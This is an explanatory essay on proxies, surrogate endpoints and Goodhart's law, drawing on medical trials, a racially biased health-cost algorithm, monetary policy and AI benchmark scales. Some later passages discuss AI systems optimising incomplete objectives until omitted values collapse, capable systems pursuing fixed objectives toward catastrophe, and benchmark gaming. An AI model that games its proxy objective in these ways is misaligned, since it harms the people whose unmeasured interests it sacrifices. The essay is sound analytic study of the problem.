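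The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first looked for a drug that reduced each patient's premature beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By the end of March 1989 they had found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and they randomly assigned these 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo. So the randomized trial included only patients whose treatment had already succeeded by the proxy measure.

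After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 taking a matching placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). The study continued with moricizine alone (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

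Premature beats remained useful for identifying patients at high risk, but they were misleading as a way to tell whether a drug would save lives. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 500 heart attack patients have a large scar on the heart and 500 have a small one, and that premature beats themselves do no harm. Of the patients with large scars, 80% have frequent premature beats and 12% die within a year. Of those with small scars, 20% have frequent premature beats and 2% die within a year.

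Among the 500 patients with frequent premature beats, 50 die (10%), against 20 of the 500 others (4%). A doctor can therefore use the beats to predict deaths without knowing about the scars. But a drug that stops all the premature beats leaves the scars as they were, so 70 patients still die. If the drug also has a side effect that kills another 30, deaths rise to 100, even though the drug is a complete success by the proxy measure. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome.

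### What evidence about treatments requires

To predict deaths, one needs to know how often patients with a given surrogate value die. To judge a treatment by the surrogate, one needs to know what happens to deaths when the treatment changes that value. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for this in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, this requires that once we know a patient's surrogate values, knowing which treatment the patient had tells us nothing more about the risk:

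P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Even a harmless drug fails in the invented example. Among patients without frequent premature beats, 4% die untreated and 7% die on the drug, because the drug has moved patients with large scars into that group. The real drugs also failed, since patients taking them had more deaths when they should have had fewer if the risk of death had depended only on premature beats.

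Prentice's criterion is hard to use. It requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A surrogate that predicted most of a drug's benefit would still fail if one small side effect changed the outcome without changing the surrogate. Passing also doesn't prove that the treatment works through the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the statistical model behind the criteria leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, such as the scars. Molenberghs (2002) adds that Prentice's practical criteria match his definition only for yes-or-no endpoints.

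Many statisticians now compare whole trials instead, to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, show how far this can differ from the pattern among patients. In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who had drug treatment before surgery, those with no cancer remaining at surgery had less than half the rate of later relapse or death of those with some remaining. Yet a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no remaining cancer explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death. In a different group of breast cancer trials, the effect on survival without a relapse explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival, so researchers could use survival without a relapse to get an answer years earlier.

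Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can predict outcomes but not treatment effects. The treatment may affect survival by another route, and patients' other characteristics may influence both the surrogate and survival. Doctors may also respond to the surrogate. If they give stronger drugs after surgery to women who still have cancer, they may cancel out the advantage of the first treatment that left fewer women with cancer.

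Correlations across individuals can still provide some evidence about interventions. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, which needed quick proxies for slow measures such as a customer's lifetime value. Provenzano ranked 69 candidate proxies both by a correlation that largely reflects how the proxy and the slow measure vary together across customers and by how well the experiments' effects on the two agreed. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Provenzano still warns that the customer-level correlation doesn't show that moving one metric moves the other. Misleading headlines, for instance, can raise clicks and lower sales even if customers who click more usually buy more.

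The same study shows that the best way to assess a proxy can depend on why one is assessing it. A company measures effects on the proxy and the goal in the same customers, so chance errors make the two effects look more closely related than they are. Suppose proxy A's true covariance with the goal is 1.0 and B's is 0.8, and shared errors add 1.0 to A's and 0.4 to B's. Subtracting these errors gives better estimates, but it shrinks the gap between A and B from 0.8 to 0.2. The noise from having few experiments stays the same, so the company would need 16 times as many experiments to pick A as reliably. In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method put 82% of pairs of proxies in the right order, against 64% for the strongest correction. A company that wants to know how closely a proxy tracks the goal should correct for shared errors, but one that only wants to choose the best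 proxy may do better without the correction.

### Health spending and health need

In the heartbeat trial, an intervention broke the link between the proxy and the goal. A proxy can also fail when people use it only to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reported such a case. American health systems were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra care to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients whose predicted costs were in the top 3% were automatically considered for the programme.

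The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care, so an accurate forecast of spending underestimated their needs.

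Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three algorithms in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label, the outcome each algorithm predicted. One label was avoidable costs, which were those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
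|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was the best of the three at finding what it was trained to predict. The differences in accuracy were modest, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first label and the last. The study's better-known rise in that share, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than a change of label. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

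An insurer planning next year's budget would have been right to use the cost label. The label made some sense even for the care programme, which aimed partly to save money. But a hospital that wanted to find the sickest patients needed a different label. It also had to assume that those patients would benefit most, which, as with the reading lessons, only evidence about the programme's effects could show.

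After seeing the results, the algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers and the company were still working on an improved version.

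### Is every measurement a proxy?

One could object that every measurement stands in for something else, so calling health spending a proxy doesn't distinguish it from any other measure. A thermometer, for example, shows only the height of a liquid, and a kitchen scale shows only how far a spring has moved.

Nearly every measurement involves an inference, but people have tested only some of these inferences for the use they make of them. Chemists knew from Regnault's comparisons how far they could trust a mercury thermometer at 350 °C. Before Obermeyer and colleagues studied the health algorithm, the evidence for it mostly concerned how well it predicted costs, which left open whether costs reflected need equally well for Black and White patients.

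*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) builds this distinction into a checklist for medical trials. Researchers who use a surrogate should report the evidence that it is valid, and whether that evidence applies to the disease, patients and treatment in their own trial. There is good evidence that blood pressure is a valid surrogate in drug trials. A review of 123 such trials with 613,815 participants found that drugs which lowered blood pressure more also prevented more strokes and heart failure. But a trial of renal denervation, which lowers blood pressure by disabling nerves to the kidneys, would need further evidence, because even among drugs the benefit varied by class.

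*proxymate* (2026), which describes a software tool for checking proxies, reports that in several applications the tool was mainly useful for rejecting proxies that people would otherwise have used in decisions. But researchers often skip such checks. Manyara and colleagues cite an audit of trials published in 2005 and 2006. Of the 109 trials that relied mainly on a surrogate, only 37 discussed whether it was valid.

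The objection has some force where nobody can observe the goal directly. Health need is harder to count than deaths, and the number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for it. Poor access to care might leave some conditions undiagnosed, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same algorithm score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients. Each of these measures has flaws, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

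### Moving a proxy to a new use

When a proxy is used in a new population, someone has to check whether its link to the goal still holds. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, offer a method that adjusts for differences such as age or severity of illness. The method assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics would respond the same way in both populations. That assumption can fail when care changes. Buyse and colleagues report that in an earlier, smaller group of advanced colorectal cancer trials, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease got worse explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later, larger group, it explained only 46%, probably in part because patients had more treatments available once their cancer had progressed.

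Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, consider how far the relationship between a surrogate and the outcome it stands in for might depart, in a new study, from the relationships seen in earlier studies. They estimate the probability that a treatment that looks good on the surrogate is harmful in the new study.

Using a proxy for a new decision can cause problems even when the population stays the same. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are the times when the automated system stopped driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that these reports are useful for monitoring each company's tests but can't by themselves rank the companies by safety. A company that tests on busy city streets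 may have more disengagements per mile than one that tests on quiet roads, even if its cars are safer. Using the reports to rank companies requires checking whether disengagements reflect safety at all, whether the cars had equal opportunities to fail, whether they drove in similar conditions, and whether the companies recorded events in the same way.

Judging an intervention by a proxy requires evidence that changing the proxy in that particular way also changes the goal. Results from earlier drugs may not apply to a drug that works differently, and rewarding people for raising a proxy can itself weaken its correlation with the goal. It is safest to keep measuring the goal as well, at least in some cases. Manyara and colleagues cite BELLINI, a trial of the cancer drug venetoclax in patients with multiple myeloma. The drug delayed disease progression, the trial's main outcome, but the investigators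 had also recorded deaths, and they stopped the trial early because more patients were dying on the drug.

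## Why do measures become less reliable when they are used as targets?

A proxy that has tracked a goal for years may stop tracking it soon after people try to raise the proxy. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who observed it in the 1970s while working on monetary policy at the Bank of England. Several processes can produce it. Some require only that people select the cases with the highest scores, while others occur because people change their behavior.

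### Goodhart, Campbell and the popular wording

Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for something they could control more directly. The Bank of England's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* explains that statistics from the late 1960s seemed to confirm a stable relationship between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates. If the relationship held, a central bank could limit spending and prices by limiting the growth of the money supply.

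In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that each country tended to target whichever measure of money had shown the most stable link with incomes. By 1975 many of these links had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures countries had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The remark was half-joking and based on limited observation, with no theory behind it.

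The British case shows how a policy can change the relationship it relies on. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) describes a banking reform of 1971. Until then the authorities had capped bank lending, and the main London banks had fixed interest rates among themselves, so banks had little reason to compete for deposits. The reform ended both arrangements. A bank short of funds could now attract more by offering depositors a higher rate, which the statistics of the 1960s couldn't have reflected. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls the experience that followed troublesome. Britain still went on to use monetary targets, and *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2020) reports that broad money, which includes bank deposits, played a key role in policy throughout those years.

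The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics. *What Is Campbell's Law* (Ravitch, 2012) quotes him as saying that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more subject it will be "to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lose this value and distort education when scores become the goal of teaching. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, so he may have had the idea before Goodhart. His claim is also broader than Goodhart's, which concerns only a statistical relationship, because he warned that the teaching gets worse too.

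Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law this way in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it a year later.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects.

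Regressional effects come from noise. Suppose a test score is the sum of a pupil's ability, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, and they correlate with ability at 1/1.25 = 0.8. If ability and luck both follow a bell curve and are unrelated, a pupil who scores M points above average has an expected ability of

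M × 1²/(1² + 0.75²) = 0.64M.

A pupil who scores 3 standard deviations above average has an expected ability only 2.4 standard deviations above average, because the correlation between score and ability is 0.8 (0.8 × 3 = 2.4). In points, the score is 3.75 above average, and on average 1.35 of those points are luck. This happens even when nobody cheats or changes their behaviour, because a school that picks high scorers picks lucky pupils along with able ones. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this.

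The test also becomes less informative among the pupils selected. In the top 1%, scores correlate with ability at only about 0.38, because the scores are so close together that luck accounts for much of the difference between them. Yet these pupils average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and no other way of using the scores would find an abler group of the same size. Whether this counts as a failure is debatable. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a forum post, counts a result as a failure only if it falls short of what people expected. By that standard, the answer depends on the school's expectations, and a school that expected an average of 3 standard deviations above the mean would count the result as a failure.

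Extremal effects occur because extreme values of a proxy may arise under different conditions from those in which its link to the goal was observed. Suppose that schools which drill their pupils for m hours a week raise comprehension by m − m³/100 points. In schools with up to 2 hours of drill, the second term is at most 0.08, so a researcher would probably leave it out and conclude that each hour adds a point. A ministry that then picks the school with the most drill as its model might choose one with 10 hours, where the gain is zero. A relationship that is correct within one range may also fail beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the highest readings go with more damage than the lower ones would suggest.

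Causal failures of a measure occur only when someone intervenes in the system it describes. An energy company may use a good model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but if it builds enough of them in one place, they slow the wind and the model no longer applies. Similarly, some drugs suppressed premature heartbeats without saving lives.

Manheim and Garrabrant also imagine a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, a skill that helps on two different tests. Suppose the variance of each score is 10, of which 3 comes from reading ability, 3 from test-taking skill and 4 from factors specific to that test. The two scores correlate at 6/10 = 0.6. If the training brings every pupil to the same level of test-taking skill, that source of variation disappears, and the correlation falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. The pupils may be no worse off, but scores on one test now predict scores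 on the other less accurately.

Adversarial effects come from people with goals of their own. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Goodhart's history of British banking contains a better documented case from the 1960s, when the authorities tried to limit total lending but firms could draw on overdrafts their banks had already agreed to. Firms that expected tighter limits had a reason to borrow early, so the prospect of a limit could increase lending.

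If designers know how people will respond to a measure, they can allow for it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, study prediction formulas that are fitted to honest data but applied to people who can alter their data at a known cost. Suppose a lender's formula gives w points for each unit of some number on an application form. Each point is worth £1 to the applicant, and inflating the number by a units costs £ka²/2. The applicant gains wa − ka²/2, which is greatest when a = w/k. This raises the score by w²/k, so doubling the weight on the number quadruples the inflation of the score. Hennessy and Goodhart's remedy is to judge each candidate formula on the data people would submit if that formula were in force.

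### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when optimising a proxy that omits part of the goal becomes harmful. The paper is about designers who give an AI system an incomplete objective, but the mathematics applies equally to a ministry with an incomplete list of indicators.

In one model, the state of the world has L attributes and people want more of each, but the proxy counts only some of them. Every attribute uses up limited resources, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. An optimiser keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

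Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

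In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but measure only the first two. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the total is 16. If revenue and engagement then rise together to 5 each, the other two fall to 5 each, and the total reaches its maximum of 20. Further optimisation reduces the total. If no value can fall below 0, the process ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

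Neth examines the model with a simpler case. Suppose we care about x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty, but can measure only x. Resources limit us to states in which 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can fall below 0. The best state is x = y = log₂10, or about 3.32 each, with a value of 6.64. Starting from (3, 3), an optimiser that raises x and gives up y only when it has to would pass through these states:

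| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first x can rise without lowering y, but by the end, gaining the last quarter of a unit of x lowers y by two units. Maximising x reduces the value from 6 to 4.25. But if we had started at (2, 2), with a value of 4, the same final state would have been a slight improvement.

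### When does optimising a proxy do harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a condition called compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy, whichever one is chosen, would eventually push true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition concerns the states that resources would allow if attributes had no lower limits. It holds if, for every level of true value, the states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that gains elsewhere can't make up for lowering an attribute indefinitely. Neth's example meets the condition, because x can never exceed log₂20, or about 4.32, however low y goes.

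Neth finds compactness too weak because of that proviso. Compactness holds in the example, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) gains from maximising x, because y cannot go below 0. If y could fall to −1, x could rise to 4.29, and the same person would lose because the value would end at 3.29. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether maximising x leaves the person better or worse off.

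The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a lowest level. A condition meant to explain the harm should still hold when only the scale changes. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all the states in the same order but is never below 0. Maximising x from (3, 3) still reduces the value, from 0.998 to 0.986. But every feasible state now has a value of at least 0, including states in which y is arbitrarily low, so the set of these states is unbounded and therefore not compact.

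Neth proposes two conditions instead.

- Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best state.
- Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than we are.

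Minimal Balance holds in the example from any starting state, because y is 3.32 in the best state. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with y at 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Both conditions need only an ordinal scale of value, so the relabelling doesn't change whether they hold.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If optimisation drives y to its minimum, and any state with y at its minimum is worse than the present, it follows almost immediately that optimisation makes things worse. Still, it gives people a useful question to ask about their own case, which is how bad things would be if they had none of what they are not measuring. A department that counts publications can probably answer this for the originality of its papers.

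The claim that optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum is the weaker part of the argument, because it depends on every attribute using up resources. If children who enjoy reading learn to read more easily, enjoyment helps to raise comprehension scores, and even a school that cares only about scores has a reason to preserve some of it. The theorem doesn't cover such cases. It also describes only where optimisation ends, not how fast it gets there, and Neth accepts that other events may interrupt the process.

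The model can also help us decide when to switch to a better measure. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the best feasible value minus the value we get by pursuing the proxy, which here is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39. If finding out what we really want and pursuing it would use up less value than that, we should do it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell would keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes whose improvement currently adds the most and the least true value for the resources used. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when true value starts to fall, which in the table means stopping near 6.58. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to tell if the effects are slow or have other causes.

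Some work on AI also suggests a limit to how far a target can be safely optimized. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) establishes conditions under which a highly capable system pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause catastrophe, while one with suitably limited capabilities does valuable work. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate this limit in advance.

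### How common are very large errors?

Even when a proxy omits nothing and nobody games it, strict selection can make it useless if a few of its errors are very large. Suppose a million pupils take a test that measures ability perfectly, except that clerks mistakenly add 10 points to one score in 10,000. Ability has a standard deviation of 1 point, so scores correlate with ability at 0.995. If a programme admits the top 1% by score, their ability averages 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, but if it admits only the top 100, it will almost certainly get the 100 pupils with clerical errors, who are no more able on average than the other pupils.

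In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the general case by writing the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it. They find that how G changes as people select for higher and higher values of M depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

To see why, suppose G lies between 0 and 1. The probability that the best option (G = 1) scores above a high threshold m is the probability that its error exceeds m − 1. For the worst option (G = 0), it is the probability that the error exceeds m.

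- If errors follow a bell curve, the best option's advantage keeps growing as m rises, so stricter selection keeps helping.
- If errors follow an exponential distribution, with the probability of exceeding x proportional to e^−λx, the best option is always e^λ times as likely to pass. Beyond a certain point, stricter selection makes no difference.
- If errors follow a power law, with the probability of exceeding x proportional to, say, 1/x^2.5, the best option is (m/(m − 1))^2.5 times as likely to pass. That is 1.30 times at m = 10 but only 1.03 times at m = 100. The stricter the selection, the less the goal matters, and the average value of G falls back to what a random choice would give.

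A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls slowly, as it does in a power law. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the danger disappears, because an extreme score then probably reflects an extreme value of the goal rather than a large error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect weak if further optimisation is useless and strong if it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead call an effect benign if the measure stops being correlated with the goal among the selected options but the goal still rises to its maximum, as with the bell curve. They call it weak if the goal stays below some level lower than its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The power-law case is strong on the earlier definition but weak on the later one, because the goal returns to its average and no lower.

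The goal can fall to its minimum only if the errors are related to it. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, worse options tend to have larger errors, much as the least competent job applicants might exaggerate the most. Selecting for very high scores then selects the worst options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal.

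These results make a high correlation much less reassuring. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough guide, selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. That fraction is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

They also simulated a recommendation system whose users come to like whatever it shows them. They drew 100,000 versions of the system and scored each with a model that underestimated this effect. The scores correlated with users' actual satisfaction at 0.8, as in the test of ability and luck. But the version with the highest score produced a satisfaction of 986, while the best version produced 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this as evidence about real systems, and nobody knows how often real proxies have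 heavy-tailed errors. The simulation does show that when scores correlate with the goal at 0.8, the highest-scoring option can be nearly as good as it looks or terrible.

### Can the popular wording be right?

The claim that a target stops being a good measure is false if taken literally. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies notes that a thermostat measures a room's temperature and also uses it as a target, yet temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. In a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies adds that if health officials running a vaccination programme aim to reduce the number of smallpox cases, that number is still a good measure of how much smallpox there is. Goodhart himself can hardly have opposed all targets, since he advised on the 1989 law that introduced inflation targeting in New Zealand.

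Davies prefers Goodhart's own wording, which is about statistical regularities. On this reading, the law applies to intermediate quantities, such as the money supply, that people target because they have correlated with something else, and not to targets that are themselves what people want. Davies would therefore describe teaching to the test as "not testing for the outcomes you want".

The cobra story supports Davies. The count of dead cobras could have been perfectly accurate throughout, but it stopped tracking the number still alive. Goodhart's wording also has an exception. A perfect thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C regardless of the weather or anything else, so the old regularity between indoor and outdoor temperature collapses because the control works.

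A reader of Davies's post objects that officials count only the smallpox cases that someone has detected or reported, so they could reduce the count by testing less. Another notes that a central bank should not compile the inflation figures by which others judge it. Davies accepts that outcomes can be hard to measure accurately but regards this as a separate problem. The two problems seem harder to separate than he suggests, because the same incentive can distort the count and weaken its link to the goal. A target close to the goal is safer mainly because it leaves fewer ways to change the number without achieving the goal.

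### Targeting as a change of purpose

Goal-relativity suggests a simple explanation of Goodhart's law. When people start using a measure for control instead of tracking, its purpose changes, and nobody has shown that it is adequate for the new purpose. In terms of Kane's method, using the money supply to track the economy requires inferring incomes and prices from it under existing conditions. Using it for control also requires assuming that whatever changes the money supply will change incomes and prices in the usual way, even once banks and borrowers know the policy. The central banks of the early 1970s had evidence only for the inference used in tracking.

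This explains the effects of selection well. In the example of the clerical errors, selecting pupils by their scores does not change the test's accuracy. The test is excellent for estimating the average ability of a million pupils, since the errors shift the average by only 0.001 points. It is good for choosing the top 1% and useless for choosing the top 100, because different errors matter for each purpose. Selection may also have contributed to Goodhart's original case. If several measures of money are about equally good, the one with the most stable record probably owes some of that stability to luck. Countries that chose their targets by past stability should therefore have expected them to become somewhat less stable, even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

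A change of purpose explains much less when people respond to the target. Suppose a district starts paying teachers a bonus for higher reading scores, and the teachers drill their pupils in the kinds of question on the test. A researcher who has long used the scores to study reading still has the same purpose, but the scores now serve it less well because more of their variation comes from drilling. The bonus has changed what causes the scores, not the standard by which anyone judges the test, so even someone who rejects goal-relativity altogether could easily describe this case.

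Some measures stay reliable when their purpose changes. A thermometer works as well when it controls a heating system as when it only tracks the temperature. A change of purpose is therefore a reason to check a measure again, but whether the measure will fail depends on how large its errors are, how the measure and the goal are causally related, and whether anyone can raise the number with less effort than achieving the goal would take.

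Selection effects and people's responses to a target need different remedies. Statistical methods can deal with many of the effects of selection. A school can multiply high scores by the right factor before relying on them, select less strictly, or test its finalists again, which would expose the clerical errors at once. But more data from before the target existed will not predict how people respond to it. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic models in the 1970s. As Goodhart's encyclopedia entry summarises it, a change in how the authorities control people gives them a reason to change their behaviour. A trial of the target is better evidence, but a one-year trial of a bonus may end before teachers have learned how to raise scores without improving reading.

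Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. Davies recommends that managers who have to rely on indirect measures use several overlapping ones, replace them regularly, and treat a bad number as a reason to investigate instead of punish. A teacher who expects a low score to lead only to a visit has less to gain from drilling pupils for the test than one who expects to lose a bonus.

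## What do AI capability scores measure, and what are they for?

Companies that build AI systems try to raise their scores on standard tests, so the scores can suffer from Goodhart effects like any other target. Even without this pressure, it is hard to say what the scores measure. The two best-known summaries of AI progress draw on similar tests of many of the same systems, yet one shows a fairly straight line and the other a steep exponential curve.

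### The same history on two scales

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because at first every system scores near zero and later every system scores near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare systems over longer periods. It joins 41 benchmarks into a single scale by assuming that

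score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates systems. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With α = 1, a system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a system 1 unit below it scores 27%, and a system 2 units above it scores 88%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It can therefore compare two systems that never took the same benchmark, as long as other systems link the benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

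METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time instead. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the system completes half the time. They wanted to express what AI can do in human terms, because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. One can write the curve as

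P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.7, the system completes about 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks.

The two formulas have the same form. In METR's, log h takes the place of capability and log t takes the place of difficulty. So if capability rises steadily, the logarithm of the horizon rises steadily too, and the horizon itself grows exponentially. According to Epoch, 5 points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index came out. An invented history at that rate looks like this:

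| Month | Capabilities index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 145 | 2 hours |
| 8 | 150 | 4 hours |
| 12 | 155 | 8 hours |
| 16 | 160 | 16 hours |

People will report steady progress if they plot the middle column and explosive growth if they plot the last one. The horizon also closely tracks an ordinary test score. On METR's tasks, each additional 6% of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

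The choice of scale affects how large an advance looks. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to minutes, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). On a logarithmic scale, the gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. GPT-2, a system from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, according to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026).

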